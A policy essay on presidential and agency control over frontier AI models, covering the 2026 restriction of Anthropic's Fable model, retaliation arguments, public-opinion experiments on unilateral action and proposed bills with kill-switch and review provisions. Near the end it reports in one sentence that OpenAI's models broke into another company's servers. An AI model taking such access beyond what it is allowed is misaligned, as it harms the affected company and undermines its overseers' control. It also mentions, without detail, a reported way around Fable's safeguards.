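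- The warning about Fable's safeguards reportedly came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to harm it.
- Officials had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back. One of them expected the restriction to last a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relates.
- Three days after the letter, Anthropic's senior technical staff were already meeting Commerce officials to negotiate a solution.
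- OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the administration, also had to limit its next model that month.

The evidence for retaliation is more circumstantial. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), an Anthropic official said the company had tested Fable with the government and received approval before releasing it on 9 June. Officials reversed themselves within three days. Commerce also restricted only Anthropic's models, which is the strongest evidence of retaliation if the company was right that GPT-5.5 and others could find the same flaws. The reversal is weaker evidence because Amazon's report may have included something that officials had missed in their own tests.

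Commerce withdrew the letter after 18 days, which fits the security explanation better than a simple wish to punish. Hegseth had called the February decision "final", and only a judge's order in March suspended it, whereas the June restriction ended through negotiation. But the deal included Anthropic's promise about future models, so a cynic could argue that officials stopped once they had what they wanted.

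Officials more likely intervened because of a security finding than because of the earlier feud. The feud may still have affected how they intervened, for instance by making them quicker to threaten penalties or slower to believe the company's account. Nobody has produced evidence of a hostile motive in June comparable to the February posts. However, the administration's actions in February had made suspicion reasonable, and it could not easily dispel that suspicion without published criteria or a published evaluation.

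### The Chokepoint State

In Just Security, the legal scholar Heath argues that the June order is part of a wider way of governing, which he calls the "Chokepoint State". The idea comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how some states control other countries' access to crucial points in economic and information networks. Heath thinks the second Trump administration increasingly governs at home in the same way, using control over access to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

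Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Officials decide in secret which models to cover, and they help choose the "trusted partners" who get those models early. Trump's order does not define that term.
2. Businesses want early access, so they try to please the people who grant it.
3. Leading developers cooperate because the arrangement gives them the government's approval and makes life harder for smaller competitors.

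Heath offers some evidence for the later steps. Soon after Trump signed the order, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become trusted partners. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the order, and the same day, his company published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI.

Heath's argument explains the incentives well, but later events support only part of it. He wrote before the letter to Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6, which show that a leading developer can lose control over its own product. This makes the arrangement look less comfortable for insiders than he suggested, though he could answer that companies learn from such losses to stay on good terms with officials. OpenAI wanted mandatory evaluations, which ought to count against the claim that insiders prefer informal discretion, but Heath thinks a mandatory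 system would entrench the same companies. If both voluntary and compulsory review count as favours to large developers, these companies' support for either is weak evidence for his argument.

Control over access could also affect the president's political rivals. Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a lecture on presidential power, describes the danger of a president using AI inside the government. A White House could answer a scandal with millions of messages tailored to individual voters, or use AI to enforce laws against every minor violation. Opponents can respond in kind only if they can use comparable models. Giving only the president's allies early access, as in the Center for American Progress's hypothetical example, would put opponents at a disadvantage.

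The danger is limited as long as developers keep releasing models at the rate Chilson described, because a model that the government has had for 30 days may be only slightly better than what anyone can buy. The danger would be much greater if officials restricted an exceptionally capable model to a circle of partners for a year, which the June order would allow if the developer agreed.

More immediately, this affects what companies are willing to say. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures against Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Voters and legislators learn much of what they know about these risks from the people who build the models. If those people keep quiet to protect a contract or a release date, the public loses information it needs to judge the president's policy.

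### The replies

Defenders can point out that every president hears from industry. Before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his White House negotiated safety commitments with leading AI companies, and nobody thinks officials should write such policies without consulting the technology's developers. This is a fair answer to the complaint that companies have access, but a weaker one to the complaint that some people have access at the decisive moment while others do not know a decision is being made. The Biden White House also published the commitments, so outsiders could see what the companies had agreed to.

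A more ambitious reply is that personal control makes clear whom to blame. Trump said he had postponed the May order because he did not like it. In the Pentagon dispute, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. The institute is a think tank close to Trump, but many of his opponents would agree that a technology executive such as Amodei, an unelected supplier, should not decide how the army fights.

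The argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy Claude on its own terms or do without it, which Lin never denied, but gives much less support to measures against Anthropic's other business. Voters can blame Trump for postponing an order, but they cannot tell whether he did so because of its contents or because of who phoned him.

The last reply is that companies lobby for statutes too. Congress can be as open to personal influence as the White House. In September a single senator, Ted Cruz, blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill. Congress can also single out companies. In 2017 it banned federal agencies from using products of the Russian software company Kaspersky, and an appeals court upheld the ban the next year, ruling that it protected government networks and was not a punishment.

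These examples weaken any claim that statutes are free of favouritism, but they also show the benefits of a public process. Cruz objected on the Senate floor and gave his reasons, and Warner could answer him and try again. In the Kaspersky case, the Constitution's ban on punishment by statute gave the company a legal argument that judges had to consider. Lobbyists who want a favour from Congress must usually persuade many people to accept a text that everyone can read, while someone with access to the president has to persuade only the president.

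### Evidence that would separate favouritism from judgment

Unequal treatment does not prove favouritism. Models and companies differ, so officials may have good reasons to restrict one model and release another, and they may need to decide before anyone can write a general rule. Lin's opinion shows what to look for when officials say they made such a judgment.

The timing of the government's stated reasons is one sign of whether it was retaliating. The memorandum justifying the designation was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision, and the Pentagon had no earlier record of a supply chain concern about Anthropic. For the June letter, the equivalent evidence would be the government's evaluation of Fable. If officials completed it before 12 June and it described a serious weakness, the suspicion of retaliation would be much weaker.

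It also matters whether the government's reasons stay the same. On 17 March a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had shown that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, he wrote only about the risks of future updates in his next declaration.

Officials' other conduct can show whether they believed what they said. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The NSA and NASA began using Mythos in April, according to news reports cited by Lin. This evidence is not conclusive, since a government might reasonably trust a company's model to find software flaws but not to help run a war.

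The most direct way to test for unequal treatment is to compare similar cases. Investigators could check whether Commerce tested GPT-5.5 with the technique that worked on Fable, and what it found. They could also check whether businesses without friends in the White House became trusted partners as often as equally qualified businesses that had them. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison to be conclusive, so investigators would need the test results, the applications and a record of who contacted whom.

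The text of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon would help a great deal in explaining why the Pentagon treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently. OpenAI announced the agreement on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a memorandum to staff that later leaked. If OpenAI accepted all lawful uses without any enforceable limit, the Pentagon treated the two companies differently because they gave different answers. If the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the same limits that it had refused from Anthropic, its explanation would be very hard to believe.

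## Whether the public accepts unilateral action

Voters rarely see the test results and contracts that would show whether a president treated an AI company fairly, but they can still object to a president deciding alone. Political scientists have tested in experiments whether Americans do object, on subjects from corporate taxes to the pandemic, and the results conflict.

### Experiments that find a cost

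In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, Reeves and Rogowski described three invented presidential candidates to about 1,700 American adults. One wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, one wanted to give corporations tax breaks, and one wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidate would "work with Congress to pass a bill", and others that he would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency". A third group read only about the policy, and none of the groups were told the candidate's party.

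Promising to act alone instead of promising a bill lowered support for the candidate by 12 percentage points on marijuana and 9 on taxes. The 3-point drop on troops could have been due to chance. Approval of how the candidate handled the issue fell further, by 19, 12 and 6 points respectively. Respondents also thought candidates who would act alone had less respect for the rule of law, and did not see them as stronger leaders.

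Unilateral action reduced approval most among people who liked the policy. Their reaction might reflect constitutional principle, but as Reeves and Rogowski point out, supporters may also want a statute because the next president cannot cancel it alone.

The same article includes a February 2015 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 48 per cent approved of presidents using executive orders. People who strongly disapproved of such orders were less likely to support nine past actions, even after allowing for party and ideology. The gap was 54 points for Obama's order on gun violence research and 20 points for Lincoln's freeing of slaves in the rebel states. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because the general question came just before the nine examples and may have influenced the answers.

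Often, though, Congress will not pass a bill, and the gap-filling argument applies to those cases. *Unilateral Inaction* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2022) tested this situation with about 4,000 people in March 2018. Everyone read about an unnamed president who wanted a new policy, failed to get it from Congress and criticised Congress for not acting. Half then read that nothing changed, and the other half read that the president acted alone. Acting alone lowered approval of the president's handling of immigration from 52 to 43 per cent. It also lowered approval by 6 points on health care and by 4 points on sanctions against a state that sponsored terrorism.

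These averages mix dislike of the method with dislike of the result, since opponents of a policy prefer a president who fails to deliver it. The supporters' answers are more informative. If the gap-filling argument matched public opinion, people who wanted the policy should have rewarded the president for acting, but Reeves and Rogowski found that they did not. Among supporters, approval fell by 1 point on immigration, which could be chance, by 5 on health care and by 6 on sanctions. Unlike the sanctions result, the health care result is hard to interpret, because the president who acted also loosened insurance regulations, a detail missing from the other version.

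### Experiments in which party matters more

Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, ran five experiments in nationally representative surveys and found much less concern about method. In one, described in their *When it comes to executive actions* (2016), everyone read that President Obama had "aggressively used unilateral executive power", and half also read that he did so because of gridlock in Congress. Reading about the gridlock made only independents more supportive of letting presidents bypass Congress. Democrats strongly supported it and almost all Republicans opposed it either way.

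In another experiment, 73 per cent of respondents backed Obama's effort to cap student loan payments when he pursued it through legislation, and 71 per cent when he acted alone. Chance could easily explain the difference, and an experiment on immigration gave a similar result. Republicans liked the loan policy less than Democrats did, but neither group cared how Obama pursued it.

Two later studies also found no general penalty for acting unilaterally. *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, by Goehring and Lowande, reports a September 2020 survey of 4,350 people about 15 topics. Each person read that Obama or Trump had taken a position, worked with Congress on a bill or signed an executive order. Which of these the president had done made no detectable difference to approval. About nine days later, the researchers recontacted just under half of the respondents and told them whether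 the policy change had happened. News of failure lowered approval of the president's handling of the topic by about 6 points, with declines in both parties.

Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, tested whether support for a policy during an emergency depends on whether it is made by executive order or by law. On 30 March 2020 they asked more than 8,000 adults about 11 possible responses to the pandemic, such as banning travel between states. Support was the same whether Trump signed an executive order or "President Trump and Republicans in Congress passed a law". Support also did not depend on how badly the virus had hit the respondent's area. The wording matters because it describes a law passed by one party, with no sign of the agreement between parties that may be much of what people value in a statute.

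| Experiment | President | Alternative to acting alone | Effect of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves and Rogowski, on candidates | Invented, no party | A bill | Support 3 to 12 points lower |
| Reeves and Rogowski, on gridlock | Unnamed | No change in policy | Approval of handling 4 to 9 points lower |
| Christenson and Kriner, on student loans | Obama | A bill | No clear difference |
| Goehring and Lowande | Obama or Trump | A bill, or only a stated position | No clear difference in approval |
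| Lowande and Rogowski | Trump | A law passed with Republicans | No clear difference |

### How far the findings fit together

Unilateral action reduced support in the experiments that did not give the president's name or party. Respondents there had little to judge except the policy and the method, whereas most of those who read "Obama" or "Trump" already had an opinion. Real directives always come from a known president, so the experiments with named presidents are probably a better guide to how the public will react to the next one. The anonymous experiments are more useful for learning what people think of the method itself.

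Goehring and Lowande's results support this reading. Their respondents thought that a president who signed an order had less respect for the rule of law, but this hardly affected their approval of him.

Opponents can make the public care more about unilateral action. Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President*, found in five further experiments that objections from Congress reduce support for it. Trump's AI directives may therefore become less popular after January 2027, when Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings on them, even if the directives do not change.

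Researchers still disagree about why people object. Reeves and Rogowski measured respondents' commitment to the rule of law before the gridlock experiment and found that the penalty was larger among those with a stronger commitment, which party loyalty alone would not predict. But Reeves, Rogowski and colleagues also found, in *The Contextual Determinants of Support for Unilateral Action* (2017), that political considerations could shift otherwise stable attitudes, so their own work is also consistent with Christenson and Kriner's explanation.

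Reeves and Rogowski also argue that experiments based on real orders understate public disapproval of unilateral action, because presidents avoid the orders that would anger the public most. This may explain the result on student loans. It is a weaker explanation for the pandemic study, because nobody had yet enacted any of the 11 policies it tested, which included dissolving Congress and delaying the 2020 election.

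### Polls on who should set AI rules

Few Americans name the president when asked who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from 12 to 15 December 2025, starting the day after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. In the poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

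This is the best available evidence on which regulator the public prefers, but someone who would rather have Congress write the rules might still accept an order while Congress fails to act. The technology industry's lead also depends partly on how the question is asked. In May 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters how much responsibility each group had for AI, instead of making them choose one. The industry and the federal government came out almost level, with 54 and 51 per cent saying "a great deal", compared with 39 per cent for the states. The question does not distinguish Congress from the president, because "the federal government" includes both.

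Other pollsters offered options outside elected politics. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Forty-eight per cent chose independent experts outside government and the industry, a third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, 21 per cent chose AI companies, and 17 per cent trusted none of the listed bodies. Both of the leading choices would normally need a statute to gain power over companies, although a president could appoint experts as advisers.

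Voters seem willing to accept temporary rules. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, another 20 per cent would let states do so indefinitely, and 16 per cent would bar them. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, so its findings call for some caution. The question was also about rules made by state legislatures, so the result doesn't show that voters would accept temporary rules from the president.

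People's trust in the federal government to regulate AI appears to depend on their party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Respondents were probably thinking of the current administration, as Christenson and Kriner would expect.

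Wording can push such answers further. In May 2026 ARI (2026) asked Republican voters whether they would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, and 77 per cent said yes. In the question, ARI told them that he could "force" China to accept American rules and keep terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. It is hard to say how many endorsed presidential control of AI policy and how many only opposed terrorism.

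The public is much clearer that it wants more caution. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which also found little confidence in either party to manage AI. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The gap may come from different questions and samples, so it does not show that opinion shifted within a month.

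Most people also want more rules for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65 per cent, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But people can want rules without trusting the president to write them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

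### The missing experiment

No poll or experiment published by early December 2026 appears to isolate how using a directive affects public acceptance of an AI policy. Two polls come close, because one asked about a bill and the other about an executive order with a similar aim. In November 2025 Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,257 likely voters about "a bill being proposed in Congress" to stop states from regulating AI. Two months later Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, told respondents that Trump had signed an executive order restricting state AI laws and asked whether states should have the power to regulate AI. Comparing the answers would not show the effect of the order, because the questions also differed in many other ways.

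Other surveys ask about a different choice. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, a week after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. The survey asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, rather than when the president and Congress disagree.

A proper test would describe one policy to everyone, such as a rule that developers must let federal officials examine a powerful new model for 30 days before release. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

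- Congress passed the rule with votes from both parties.
- A federal agency adopted it after taking public comments.
- The president imposed it by executive order after Congress failed to act.
- There is no federal rule, and each company decides when its model is safe.

The last version matters because defenders of directives usually compare them with having no rule. Half of each group should read about a named president and half about an unnamed one, to show how much party changes the result. Respondents should say whether they support the policy, whether the government had the right to make it that way, and whether a company that disagrees should obey.

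Researchers would need roughly 1,570 respondents per version, or 6,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two versions, assuming about half of people support the rule. Lowande and Rogowski surveyed more people than that in one day. Comparing Democrats with Republicans, or named with unnamed presidents, would require more respondents.

Researchers could add versions based on the events of 2026, such as a confidential letter to one company or a framework with secret terms. Most Americans have probably never thought about whether an is-informed letter is a proper way to make policy, so their answers might depend heavily on how the question describes one.

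### What acceptance can show

Even a perfect experiment would measure only whether people accept an order, which doesn't establish whether the order is justified. According to Lowande and Rogowski, a plurality of Americans supported Roosevelt's order to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In Reeves and Rogowski's 2015 survey, only 19 per cent approved of it, but the order had been unjust from the start. An order can also be proper when many people resent it, as Truman's 1948 order to desegregate the armed forces was, despite strong resistance within the Army. If officials had good evidence and clear legal authority to withdraw a dangerous model, its customers' anger would not make the decision any less justified.

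In *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority*, Braman gave students and online volunteers an article about a proposed presidential action and found that they thought differently about whether it was desirable and whether it was legitimate. Answers to the poll question "Do you support this order?" are therefore weak evidence of whether people think the president had the right to issue it.

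Public opinion is still relevant to justification if, as Beetham argued, legitimacy depends partly on people's beliefs. In that case, it matters that respondents associate acting alone with less respect for the rule of law, even when they still support the president. Public opinion also bears on the claim that elections hold presidents to account, because a president has little reason to avoid a method that voters dislike but rarely punish.

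A lack of protest is weaker evidence of public acceptance than an informed answer in a survey. Goehring and Lowande cite a count showing that the *New York Times* mentioned only about 15 unilateral actions a year between 2001 and 2018. Few voters can have formed a view of the voluntary framework, whose text the government still withholds, so the lack of protest against it cannot count as consent.

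## Ways to keep speed at a lower cost

Voters could judge the voluntary framework if the White House published it, and publication would not delay any model's review. Other reforms would also cause little delay, because officials can act first and explain themselves, answer comments or seek approval afterwards. But some of the best-known proposals would not have affected the restriction on Fable in June 2026.

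### Publishing the criteria and the legal basis

Congress could require officials to publish how they choose covered models and trusted partners, how a review works, and which statute they rely on, though the tests could stay secret. Outsiders could then criticise the criteria even if nobody had consulted them, and a company that suspected favouritism could check whether officials had followed their own rules.

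One obstacle is that the criteria may not exist. In late June the writer at the Foundation for American Innovation observed that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. A duty to publish the criteria would force officials to decide on them, which can take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Officials would do better to publish rough criteria early and revise them.

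The duty to prepare a technical assessment before suspending a model should not depend on whether officials have already published methods for it. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after finding it dangerous. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making that finding, but only if the department had already published relevant methods, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment.

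### Comments after a rule takes effect

An agency can put a rule into force immediately and take comments while it applies, which partly answers the objection about notice and comment. But officials have less reason to listen once companies have paid to comply, as the unanswered comments in the GAO's sample suggest.

Congress could let an agency issue a rule immediately but have it expire unless the agency responds to public comments and finalizes it by a deadline. Tax law already has a similar limit. Since 1988, the Treasury has had to issue any temporary tax regulation as a proposal too, and the temporary version expires within three years. Three years is too long for a rule about frontier models, but a limit of six months or a year would leave time to answer comments.

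The July FRONTIER Act separates urgent decisions from general ones. Emergency orders need no public comment. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Commerce must make rules on three subjects, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, by notice and comment within 180 days. Rules usually take more than twice that long. Agencies often miss such deadlines, but a late rule on safety plans does much less harm than a late response to a dangerous model.

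### Reasons and a judge for an order to one company

Public comment is poorly suited to an order that restricts a single company. The company mainly needs to know the reasons for the order and to have someone independent hear its response. Providing both would address the objections about weak court review and unequal treatment.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge has good reason to extend it. The person it restrains can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice. Congress could apply the same timetable to an executive-branch order against an AI developer. The order would stay in force while a judge reviewed it, so the review would not keep a dangerous model on the market longer. The judge could read classified evidence in private.

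Officials should also have to give their reasons on the day they issue the order. Reasons written later, like the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic, are easier to tailor to a lawsuit. If officials already have evidence against a model, summarising it should take only hours, and if they cannot do so, that is a reason to doubt the order.

### Expiry, and who can renew

An automatic end date does not delay the initial action, but its value depends on who can extend it. A national emergency already ends after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents do routinely. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a final order against a model would lapse after 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new written finding for each renewal. That requirement is more demanding than the president's annual notice, but the official who wanted the restriction would still decide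 whether to keep it.

Ratification gives that decision to Congress. An executive measure lapses unless both houses vote to approve it, so the president needs a majority in each house rather than the one-third of one house that can sustain a veto. The best-known recent version is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 after President Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall. Congress has not passed the bill, which would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it and would require another vote each year to continue it.

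The effect depends on what senators want. In the earlier example of 100 senators, the old law is at 30 on the scale of strictness and the president's directive survives at 60. Suppose the directive now needs a simple majority to continue:

- If the senators in the middle want 50, the directive is 10 points from their preference and the old law is 20 points away. They ratify it.
- If they want 40, the old law is closer. The directive lapses, although under the present rules it would have survived.

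Ratification therefore removes directives that a majority likes less than the old law. But senators who want 50 still have to accept 60 unless they can amend the text, so the majority does not get its first choice. The rule also needs to guarantee a vote that senators cannot filibuster. Otherwise the president would need the vote of the 41st senator, who wants 40 and will accept nothing above 50, and after its first 30 days the directive could go no further than an ordinary statute.

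The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter scheme for responding to terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He feared that each renewal of emergency powers would make the next one easier. Under his plan, the president could act alone for a week or two at most. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the powers for two or three months. Another two months would need 60 per cent, the next two 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to have a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that the president's allies could not keep the evidence from Congress.

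Under the scheme, a restriction that Congress approved for two months at the end of June 2026 would have needed 70 per cent support to stay in force through December and 80 per cent after that. These rising majorities suit a danger that fades, as the threat after a terrorist attack may. A dangerous model does not become less capable after six months, yet 21 senators could then put it back on the market by voting against renewal. Ackerman's defenders can answer that Congress should use those months to pass an ordinary statute, which would need no later renewal, but this answer is persuasive only if Congress can pass one.

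Gridlock is also the main objection to any plan that needs more votes in Congress. O'Keefe (2026) addresses it in a related proposal, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which would have Congress approve in advance any government use of advanced AI in areas open to abuse, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. He accepts the worry that a divided Congress could cripple the government, but thinks the alternative is worse. He would also create an expert office within Congress, with separate staff for each party and clearance to examine classified systems. Ratification votes on frontier models would need similar help, since members would otherwise have to rely on the officials whose decision they were judging.

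### The June restriction as a test

The restriction on Fable ran from 12 to 30 June. The table shows when each safeguard would have taken effect if Anthropic had used it on the first day.

| Safeguard | Date | Was Fable still restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons served with the order | 12 June | Yes |
| Copy of the order to Congress within 3 days | 15 June | Yes |
| Request to a judge on two days' notice | About 16 June | Yes |
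| Official ruling within 14 days on a request to lift the order | 26 June | Yes |
| Official ruling within 30 days after a hearing | 12 July | No |
| Ratification by Congress within 30 days | 12 July | No |
| Automatic expiry after 45 days | 27 July | No |

A 30-day ratification rule would never have applied to Commerce's restriction, which ended before the deadline. The ARTICLE ONE Act would not have covered the restriction even if it had lasted longer, because Commerce acted without a declared emergency. Congress could shorten the deadline to two weeks, but members would struggle to learn enough about a model to vote on it that quickly.

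If officials had been required to give written reasons on the first evening, they could have described the way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic's refusal to fix it, assuming David Sacks's account was right. If Anthropic's account was right, they would have had trouble explaining why they restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5. A three-day notice rule would also have given committees something to examine that Monday, when members instead had to ask for the criteria by letter.

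Prompt court review would also have come in time, though Anthropic was soon negotiating with Commerce and might have preferred a deal to a lawsuit. Even then, a realistic chance of winning in court within a week would have given the company more bargaining power over its promise about future models.

Ratification suits lasting measures, such as the voluntary framework and Executive Order 14409, which has no end date. A vote after 30 days would have required the administration to show Congress the framework's text by the end of August. Congress would have to write the rule broadly, because officials call the framework voluntary and could claim that it restricts nobody.

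### What the 2026 bills would change

| Bill | Who could stop a model | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Written reasons, an administrative hearing and court review of final orders |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in Commerce, which must approve each release | Testing by independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary | Safety standards set in advance |
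| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Consultation with two other senior officials |

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. In the order, the Secretary would have to describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the restriction. The order could apply to particular users or uses, so officials could exempt American customers if the developer could separate them from other users.

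The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the stated conditions were met or the danger had passed. Under that rule, Lutnick could not lawfully have kept Fable off the market merely to obtain a promise about other products. The rule would also bar a Secretary from letting a provisional order end and then issuing another on the same facts, a risk when officials can withdraw an order before a judge rules.

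The bill is weaker on court review. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could examine a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. An order like the one of 12 June could therefore run for up to 45 days without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Allowing a court challenge within days, while the order stayed in force, would fix this with little loss of speed.

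Another provision would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In June, however, Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence. A later Secretary could say that the concern was espionage, not catastrophe, and keep using export controls. The company would then have to prove the real reason, which is difficult without the government's records.

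Two think tank proposals would help to close this gap. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Beier and MacCarthy argue that a new AI statute would achieve little if officials could bypass it with export control letters. They want Congress to hold those letters to the same standards as the rest of the law. The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would prevent officials from choosing the statute with the fewest safeguards. The override would be weak, though, because the president could veto it, a problem that ratification would avoid.

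*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a simpler approach, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran after OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and also cited the White House's restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a news article on his office's website. Requiring a working off switch could save time in an emergency. But the president can dismiss all three officials, so consultation among them does little to answer the objection about personal control.

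In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This could save time, since testing would not have to wait for a finished product. The 18-month delay before most of the bill takes effect is more worrying, because according to Hashim and colleagues the Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. During the delay, officials might have the power to stop a model without the standards that would help others judge whether they had used that power properly.

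Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would mainly slow developers, who would need approval for every advanced model, including harmless ones. Beier and MacCarthy, who also favour licences, suggest limiting the delay by treating a safety audit as approved if the government does not act within a set time. The review of large mergers works similarly. Companies notify the government and can usually complete the deal after 30 days if officials have not asked for more information.

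A review deadline protects developers from a slow regulator, but it can also let a dangerous model through because nobody had time to test it. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem about a plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to review models. Developers could release a model if its review ran late, so the plan would constrain them only to the extent that the centre had enough staff and equipment. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months. At that rate, the centre would have had an average of two 30-day reviews under way at a time.

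### Exemptions that Congress votes for

Some people think these proposals keep too much procedure. Mark and Scher argue that an approval system for AI would need to be quicker and more flexible than those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too burdensome. They also conclude, citing the major questions doctrine, that Congress must authorize such a system. Congress could address both points by creating an AI regulator and exempting its urgent decisions from notice and comment.

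If Congress exempted a regulator from some safeguards, the regulator might act as fast as a president does by directive. The exemption would also be easier to justify than one chosen by a president, who both judges whether the case is urgent and gains the power that urgency brings. Members of Congress would vote in public before they knew which companies the exemption would affect or which presidents would control its use. A member who trusts the current president would have to consider what the next one might do with the same power. Congress could also replace the safeguards it removed with others, as it did in the Defense Production Act.

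Congress voted in 2018 for the export control exemption behind the June letter, but the legislators could hardly have agreed to its use against a chatbot's customers. A vote in Congress is therefore not enough to make an exemption democratically legitimate. An exemption has a better claim to democratic consent if it names frontier models and the decisions it covers. It should also expire after a few years, so that members who have seen how officials used it can decide whether to renew it.

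### Delay and the temptation to use the power

Opponents of these safeguards can argue that even a short duty to explain will make officials hesitate. The evidence about a new model is often uncertain, and an official who expects to face a judge within days may wait for better evidence while hackers use the model. Companies can also write safeguards to protect themselves. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

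How much review slows an order depends largely on whether the order takes effect first. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an order would bind the company as soon as officials served it, and a lawsuit would not suspend it unless the court decided otherwise. Congress could further reduce officials' hesitation by requiring less proof for the initial order and more for each renewal. Officials might still sometimes hold back when they should act, which would do harm, but so does issuing an order on weak evidence. Fable's customers suffered that kind of harm if Fable's weakness was as minor as Anthropic said.

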